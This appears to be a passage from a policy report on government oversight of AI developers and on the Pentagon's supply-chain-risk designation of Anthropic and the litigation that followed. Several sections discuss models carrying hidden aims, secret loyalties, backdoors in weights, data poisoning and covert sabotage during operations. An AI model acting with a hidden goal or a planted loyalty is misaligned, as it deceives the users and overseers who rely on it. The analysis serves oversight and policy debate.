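The benefit of placing government personnel inside a developer depends on how the developer might be compromised. An adviser with access to classified intelligence could warn of a foreign intelligence service's methods before the company sees them in its own logs. If the company doesn't know what its AI agents are doing, an inspector could choose which agent transcripts to read instead of relying on the company's selection. An evaluator could search post-training data for evidence that a model has a hidden aim. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment, this worked far better than sending the model prompts.

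Dishonest executives are harder to catch because they can limit a secret project to a few people and schedule the work for when inspectors are away. But an engineer who learns of the project could tell an independent inspector on site. RAND's first model includes whistleblower protection for much the same reason, and an embedded inspector might hear of a concern before the engineer is ready to make a formal complaint.

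Placing officials inside an AI company does not remove the technical limits on what they can verify. British engineers read Huawei's source code for years without being able to rule out a hidden function, and an official with access to a model's billions of weights would be no better able to rule one out.

### Expertise and capture

Few officials would be needed. Four at each of the six companies that signed the accord would total 24, about 13% of the 184 staff that IFP has recommended for CAISI. It would be much harder to find 24 people who can follow a frontier training run and will accept a government salary.

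Many of those people have worked for the companies they would inspect. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to direct CAISI. SecureWorld reports that he lost the job after four days, when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic. OpenAI proposes faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary tours of duty in government. These measures would bring in expertise, but an official who expects to return to industry soon has a reason not to offend a future employer.

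Inspectors can also come to see things as the company does, a problem known as regulatory capture. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which some of her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the firm. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, and the recordings became public in 2014. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

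To keep resident inspectors from becoming too friendly with the staff they oversee, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally limits them to seven years at one site. For AI, where the work changes quickly, a posting of a year or two might be better. But an inspector who moves from one developer to the next takes along knowledge of the first developer's trade secrets. The government could instead keep each inspector at a single company and have a second team elsewhere review the findings. This would protect secrets better and still expose an inspector who had become too friendly.

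### Political pressure and spies

An official who sits beside the people writing post-training examples could influence what a model says about politics without giving an order. In July 2025, President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow principles his order called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency can reasonably refuse to buy a slanted product, but an official privately suggesting changes to a model that millions of other people use is more dangerous, especially when the company depends on the government for contracts or export permission.

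In the worst case, officials could have a model trained with a secret loyalty to the government of the day. Embedding officials would then have created the kind of compromise it was supposed to detect. Read-only access reduces this danger. So would a rule that officials make any request to change a model in writing, with copies to the company's board and to congressional committees of both parties.

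Government staff embedded in an AI company may themselves be spies, and a security clearance does not guarantee loyalty. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. Embedded staff would be attractive recruits because they could see a developer's defences from the inside. They should work on the company's machines, copy nothing without approval, and leave access logs that the company can check.

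The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and a frontier model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. A developer might reasonably worry that an NSA tester would keep some of those flaws secret for later use. Foreign customers could fear that the agency had tampered with the model, just as Americans fear Chinese influence over DeepSeek. CAISI has no intelligence mission, so it is better suited to supply embedded evaluators, while the NSA could give security advice from outside.

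### Voluntary, contractual or compelled entry

Voluntary entry is the quickest to arrange because it doesn't require action by Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-level access within hours of each other. Voluntary entry works best when the company wants help, for instance after a break-in. But a company with something to hide can narrow the evaluators' access or ask them to leave.

A contract gives officials firmer rights. The Pentagon could make inspection of post-training data a condition of buying a model for classified work, and refuse later versions if the developer broke the agreement. Both sides would know the terms before the government depended on the product. But a large customer can also use a contract to demand more than security, as the dispute over "all lawful uses" showed. The inspection clause should therefore be separate from any clause about what the customer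 may do with the model, so that a disagreement about one isn't used as evidence in a dispute about the other.

Only a law could bind developers that refuse both. It would raise a question under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches of businesses as well as homes. Officials may inspect some closely regulated industries without a warrant, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress could require a warrant for contested visits, or license the largest training runs and make inspection a condition of the licence, as it does for nuclear reactors. Licensing would give resident inspectors the strongest legal basis, but it would also give the government power over who may build frontier models.

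## Exclusion, milder measures and the developer's right to be heard

An official who decides that an AI developer is a risk must then choose a response, which can range from an extra contract clause to a government-wide ban. Different responses suit different kinds of security compromise. Both statutes in the Anthropic case allow exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, so the case for exclusion depends partly on what milder measures could achieve.

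### From a contract clause to a government-wide ban

The table runs from the mildest measure to the harshest.

| Measure | What it can do | Developer it suits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Require notice of updates, reports of break-ins and a guaranteed period of supply | One that openly acts on its own account | Anything the developer hides or does not know |
| Isolation and independent testing | Block later interference and catch some faults before use | One that is penetrated, controlled or unaware of a fault | A backdoor already in the weights |
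| A second supplier | Keep work going if one model fails or refuses a task | One that limits use or may withdraw | Tampering that nobody has noticed |
| Ending a contract | Stop the agency's direct purchases | One whose terms or security the agency will not accept | The same model inside another contractor's product |
| Exclusion from one agency's procurements | Keep the developer out as contractor and subcontractor | One that is controlled, or that may secretly sabotage its product | Contractors' own use of the model |
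| A ban on contractors' use | Keep the model out of all work done for the agency | The same, where tampered output could reach the agency | Contractors' other business |
| A ban across government | Remove the product from every agency | One whose controller threatens every agency, as officials believed of Kaspersky | Private customers |

If spies have broken into a developer, an agency can refuse new versions until investigators know what the spies reached, and keep using an older version that it has already tested. A permanent ban would remain in force after the problem was fixed. If a foreign government can give the developer orders, contract terms offer little protection, because the developer may have to break them and keep that secret. Isolating the model from outside connections helps more, but exclusion may be justified where the model could do serious damage even without them.

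A fault that the developer has not noticed calls mainly for testing. Excluding the developer may achieve little, because a poisoned web page that caused the fault can also end up in a replacement model's training data. A second supplier therefore protects an agency better against losing a service than against tampering.

A developer that openly refuses certain work is easier to deal with, because the agency can buy another model for that work. The Department of War could object that it cannot always predict which tasks the developer's limits will block, and that a commander cannot change suppliers during an operation. This is a good reason to keep Claude out of a weapon system altogether, but a much weaker reason to remove it from an office that uses it to summarise documents.

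In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin noted that the department could have used its ordinary procurement powers to remove the company's products. The Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts the designation with winding down the relationship through ordinary channels. The government replied that ordinary procurement powers would not sufficiently address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is its best argument for doing more than ending a contract, since Claude reached the military through other companies' platforms.

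Lin answered that Under Secretary Michael never gave this reason in the memorandum, and that ordinary rules seem able to deal with risky subcontractors. Her example does not fit the case well. It is a rule against subcontracts over $45,000 with companies the government has suspended or debarred (formally barred from contracts), and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. The government had not debarred Anthropic through that process, and the company could argue that the ordinary version of Claude is an off-the-shelf product. It would have been simpler to specify in sensitive contracts which models the contractor could use.

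### Notice, findings and the exception for urgency

Both statutes let the Secretary skip much of the usual process for barring a contractor, but they put other steps in its place.

| Step | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal advice | Consultation with procurement and other officials; department rules add a joint recommendation and an intelligence risk assessment | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
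| Notice to the supplier before the decision | Not in the statute | Yes, with the supporting information as far as security allows |
| Supplier's reply before the decision | Not in the statute | 30 days to submit information and arguments |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the scope of the exclusion |
| Report to Congress | Yes, with the milder measures considered and why they would not do | Yes |
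| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | The agency may act first, then give notice and consider the reply as soon as practicable |

Judge Lin thought Congress had left prior notice out of Section 3252 because it expected most targets to be hostile foreign actors, who generally have no due process rights. Section 4713 normally lets the supplier respond in writing before the agency decides. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier that loses has 60 days from the notice to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision.

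Secretary Hegseth used the exception for urgency. On March 3 he determined that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic could therefore object only after the exclusion had taken effect. The department finished reconsidering on June 3, 91 days after Anthropic received notice. By then about half of the 180 days for removing the company's products had passed.

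Judge Lin found that the department had not properly followed the steps in Section 3252. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record did not show that anyone had considered any. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion of such measures that the statute requires. Michael later declared that the department had considered less intrusive measures, but he did not name one. Lin also held that the department had broken its own regulations by letting Michael write the risk assessment.

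The government conceded procedural errors but called them harmless, citing Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action". Under the test Lin applied, an agency's error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision. She thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more, and that nobody could tell what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. Her ruling on the statutory definition was enough to defeat the designation, but the procedural errors were a separate ground for setting it aside.

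The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under Section 4713. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court quickly dismissed Anthropic's argument that the department had milder options. It also held that the late hearing had not prejudiced Anthropic, because the company eventually responded and its answers did not change the Secretary's findings.

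This reasoning gives little weight to when a company is heard. Hegseth had told the public on February 27 that his decision was final. An official who has publicly committed to a decision will find it harder to accept a correction in April than a private one in February. The majority could answer that the statute expressly permits a late hearing in urgent cases, and that Congress must have known such hearings would sometimes be less effective. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the case was urgent.

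The department's strongest reason for rejecting milder measures is that its own tests could miss hidden behaviour. That would explain why testing alone was not enough, but not why the department could not have used another supplier for the disputed work, or excluded Claude from weapons while continuing to use it elsewhere.

### Whether Anthropic should have been heard first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company can show a loss of liberty if the government has damaged its reputation and also deprived it of a benefit to which it has a legal right. A disparaging statement by an official is not enough on its own.

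Judge Lin found both, because the designation officially labelled Anthropic an adversary of the United States and the government's actions took away its right to be considered for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision of August 18 about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That court had held that the government must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written rebuttal, unless it shows a particular need for haste.

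The government argued that Anthropic could seek reconsideration or go to court afterwards, but Lin found no urgency that justified delaying its chance to respond. Anthropic knew the department disliked its contract terms, but did not learn the factual basis for calling it a security risk until it sued. The government later filed its entire administrative record publicly, which made it hard to argue that secrecy had prevented earlier disclosure.

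If Anthropic had been given a chance to reply, an exchange of letters might have removed Michael's fear that it could alter Claude during an operation, a concern the government dropped once the case was in court. The department would still have worried about future versions, but Lin pointed out that it controlled when to deploy them and so could have heard from Anthropic first.

The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a chance to contest the decision, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the court also cited the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute. The war could plausibly distinguish the case from Hesai's, which the same court had decided five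 weeks earlier.

Anthropic replied that a department in such a hurry would not have kept using Claude for up to six months. The majority was unpersuaded and described the government's continuing work with the company as limited. A six-month phase-out can be consistent with real urgency, since switching off a tool that units rely on in wartime could be more dangerous than keeping it a little longer. But the need for gradual removal does not explain why the department couldn't spend the first week or two hearing from Anthropic before making a decision.

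### Speech or a contract term

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing a company, including one of its own suppliers, for criticising it. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Under the test Judge Lin applied, the government then had to show that it would have done the same without the criticism.

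Government lawyers said the case was about a contract, not speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had also argued publicly about how far the state should use AI for surveillance and war. She cited the government's own words as evidence of its motive. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of giving "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of the company's hostility in the press. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin found no mention in the record of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public, although Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years.

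She also rejected some evidence that the government added later. Amodei had written an internal memo accusing the department and OpenAI of "straight up lies" about their new agreement. The memo could not have been one of the officials' reasons for the designation, because a news site published it on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, and nothing suggested that officials had seen it earlier.

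The Washington majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered a materially adverse action, but it found "no causal connection" between the two (quoted by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer). In its view, the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) takes its headline from this holding.

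The sequence of events supports this explanation. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on the contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government work. Lin read one government filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms, because officials feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. That is hard to reconcile with an ultimatum that left the company the option of accepting.

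News of the dispute had been circulating for weeks when Hegseth made his threat, and Amodei had published a long essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January. The announcements also denounced the company's ideology, which a department concerned only with a contract term had no need to do. The officials may have been reacting to both Anthropic's refusal and its public statements. If so, the result depends on what they would have done had Anthropic refused just as firmly but said nothing in public.

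The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic if it had wanted to punish the company's speech. Lin thought officials were pursuing a quiet deal while making a public example of the company. The continued negotiations, including Michael's hopeful email of March 4, are consistent with both explanations.

Lin also found the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act inconsistent with a genuine security fear. Based on this inconsistency and the later talks about Mythos, she concluded that the security interest was too weak to outweigh Anthropic's right to speak.

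Courts give the government more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over the general public's, because agencies need to get their work done. Lin held that this looser standard did not apply because officials had gone well beyond choosing a supplier by ordering every agency to stop using Claude and telling military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. She added that the government would lose even if it did apply.

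The difference in scope explains part of the disagreement between the courts. Lin judged the announcements by Trump and Hegseth together with the Section 3252 designation. In Washington, Anthropic challenged the department's exclusion under Section 4713, a narrower measure that looks more like a purchasing decision. But both courts also had to decide why Hegseth acted, and they disagree on that question of fact.

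### What contractors may still do

The ban now in force is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced on February 27, under which no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, his wording would have barred a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

| Use of Claude by a military contractor | Position after the September ruling |
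|---|---|
| In work for the Department of War | Not allowed |
| As part of a product or service sold to the department | Not allowed |
| In work for a civilian agency | The ruling does not forbid it, but the agency may choose another model |
| For private customers | Allowed |
| For the contractor's own payroll, marketing or other office work | Unsettled where the work supports a defence contract |

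In California, government lawyers said the Section 3252 designation legally excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor in procurements involving national security systems. They did not defend Hegseth's broader ban but would not agree to an injunction against it, and one told Judge Lin that the department "will take action as needed". She thought the department could enforce such a ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

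Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation, so the lawyers' statements about its reach do not define the remaining exclusion. The Chief Information Officer's memorandum covers all of the department's systems and networks, including those unrelated to national security. It also requires officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies. National Law Review summarises the resulting rule as a ban on contractors using Anthropic's products in work for the department.

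ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole. Soon after the designation, Amodei had argued that, for private businesses, the law applied only to the use of Claude in defence contract work. Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* reported that Microsoft would continue working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

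Office work is harder to classify. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors with two standard procurement clauses in their agreements, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. The duty to stop covers use "as part of the performance of the contract", and the firm expects disputes over administrative tasks to depend on the facts of each case. Using Claude to prepare invoices for a missile contract is more likely to be covered than using it for the company's tax return.

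These clauses may not apply, because they refer to exclusion orders made through the Federal Acquisition Security Council's process, like the one against Acronis, and Hegseth did not use that process. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reported in the spring that the government had issued no such order against Anthropic. A contractor should therefore look first for a specific ban in its own contract or in written instructions from the department.

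President Trump issued a separate order to every agency. Within days, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked Claude, the Treasury had announced it was dropping Anthropic's products, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders. Lin ruled that the Department of War and eight other agencies acted unlawfully when they ended their use of Claude under the February orders. She found that five more, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. Her order allows any agency to stop using Claude for lawful reasons of its own.

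### Removal, lost business and replacement suppliers

The 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products, counted from March 5, ended on about September 1. More than three weeks later, ETV Bharat reported that the appeals ruling let the department "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests the work was unfinished. Neither the coverage of the ruling nor the California record includes the number of systems cleared or the amount spent, so there is no good measure of how the removal has gone.

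The National Security Agency reportedly deployed Mythos in April, a month after its parent, the Department of War, ordered its components to remove the company's products from all systems. This suggests that removal was not uniform. Officials may have allowed an exception for cyber defence. If so, they had found a less intrusive option than complete removal for at least one office.

Accounts differ on whether the government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case says the department cancelled them after the designation, but the government argued in California that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The government's statement is the better evidence, because officials would know whether they had cancelled a contract.

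Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the department by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut these figures in court, but they are the company's own forecast, submitted in a lawsuit it brought. Anthropic also assumed that it would lose all business with federal agencies and defence contractors, which is much more than the remaining designation requires.

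The effects that Anthropic documented before the March injunction were smaller and do not add up to billions of dollars. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company or fears about dealing with it. Several law firms advised contractors that it might be best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. These examples show that the announcements affected companies outside defence.

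The government cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Judge Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction had by then blocked most of the restrictions. But the Section 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that a ban limited to defence work has not crippled the company. The growth does not show how much Anthropic would have earned without the ban.

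In a brief to Lin, trade associations described broader disruption, including terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that had to redesign products for the government because the products contained Claude or work done with its help. The associations represent those companies and gave no total cost in the passages Lin quoted. Their account is plausible because a contractor may find it hard to identify all the code that Claude helped write.

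OpenAI took over the deal that Anthropic lost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic calls Pentagon's supply chain risk label illegal*. The department has published no comparison showing whether its other suppliers can replace Claude on classified networks without a loss of quality. In a leaked memo, Amodei claimed that OpenAI and the department had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". If this layer exists, the department may have accepted some technical limits from OpenAI, but a rival's angry memo is poor evidence of what those limits are.

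### Wartime discretion and its limits

Supporters of broad discretion argue that officials, unlike a software company's executives, answer to the President, Congress and the public for how a war is fought, including when a weapon fails. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) told the appeals court that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

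In an opinion quoted by MeriTalk, Judge Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract limits through training, the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". A commander cannot wait for a court to decide whether that fear is justified, since the Washington case took more than six months even on an expedited schedule.

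This is a strong argument for letting the department choose its tools and act before anyone has proved a danger. It is a weaker argument for barring a company from every office in the department, or for calling it a national security risk when officials could simply stop buying from it. Exclusion is faster and also reaches subcontractors, but the department should be able to explain why it needs the speed and the wider reach.

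The first argument for limits is the risk of retaliation. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. If courts accept a loss of trust as a security reason without asking what caused it, an official can punish a critic and call it risk management. In *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Metz reported Anthropic's argument that the principle affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

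Judge Henderson's worry about contractors that enforce lawful restrictions also applies outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without adequate protection. The requirement to find that exclusion is necessary would be more reassuring if the court had examined that finding more closely in Anthropic's case.

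Broad discretion could also make the department less secure. If the next developer hid its limits to avoid being treated as Anthropic was, the department might discover them only during an operation, which is what it feared from Anthropic. A more scrupulous company might avoid defence work, leaving the department more dependent on fewer suppliers.

So far these effects are predictions. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned in the spring that using emergency supply chain powers in a contract dispute could make it harder for the government to obtain the best technology. In the California case, 38 employees of AI companies said the government's actions threatened to discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Both groups have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI took the work, so at least one leading developer was not deterred, but there would be no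 public sign if a company had decided to hide its limits.

The department could still have protected its soldiers if it had been required to give reasons and hear the supplier. It could have stopped installing Claude in new weapon systems on February 27, sent Anthropic its evidence the same day and asked for a reply within a week, since Claude was going to stay in service for months anyway. Officials could have used that week to write down why testing, a second supplier or a narrower exclusion would not work.
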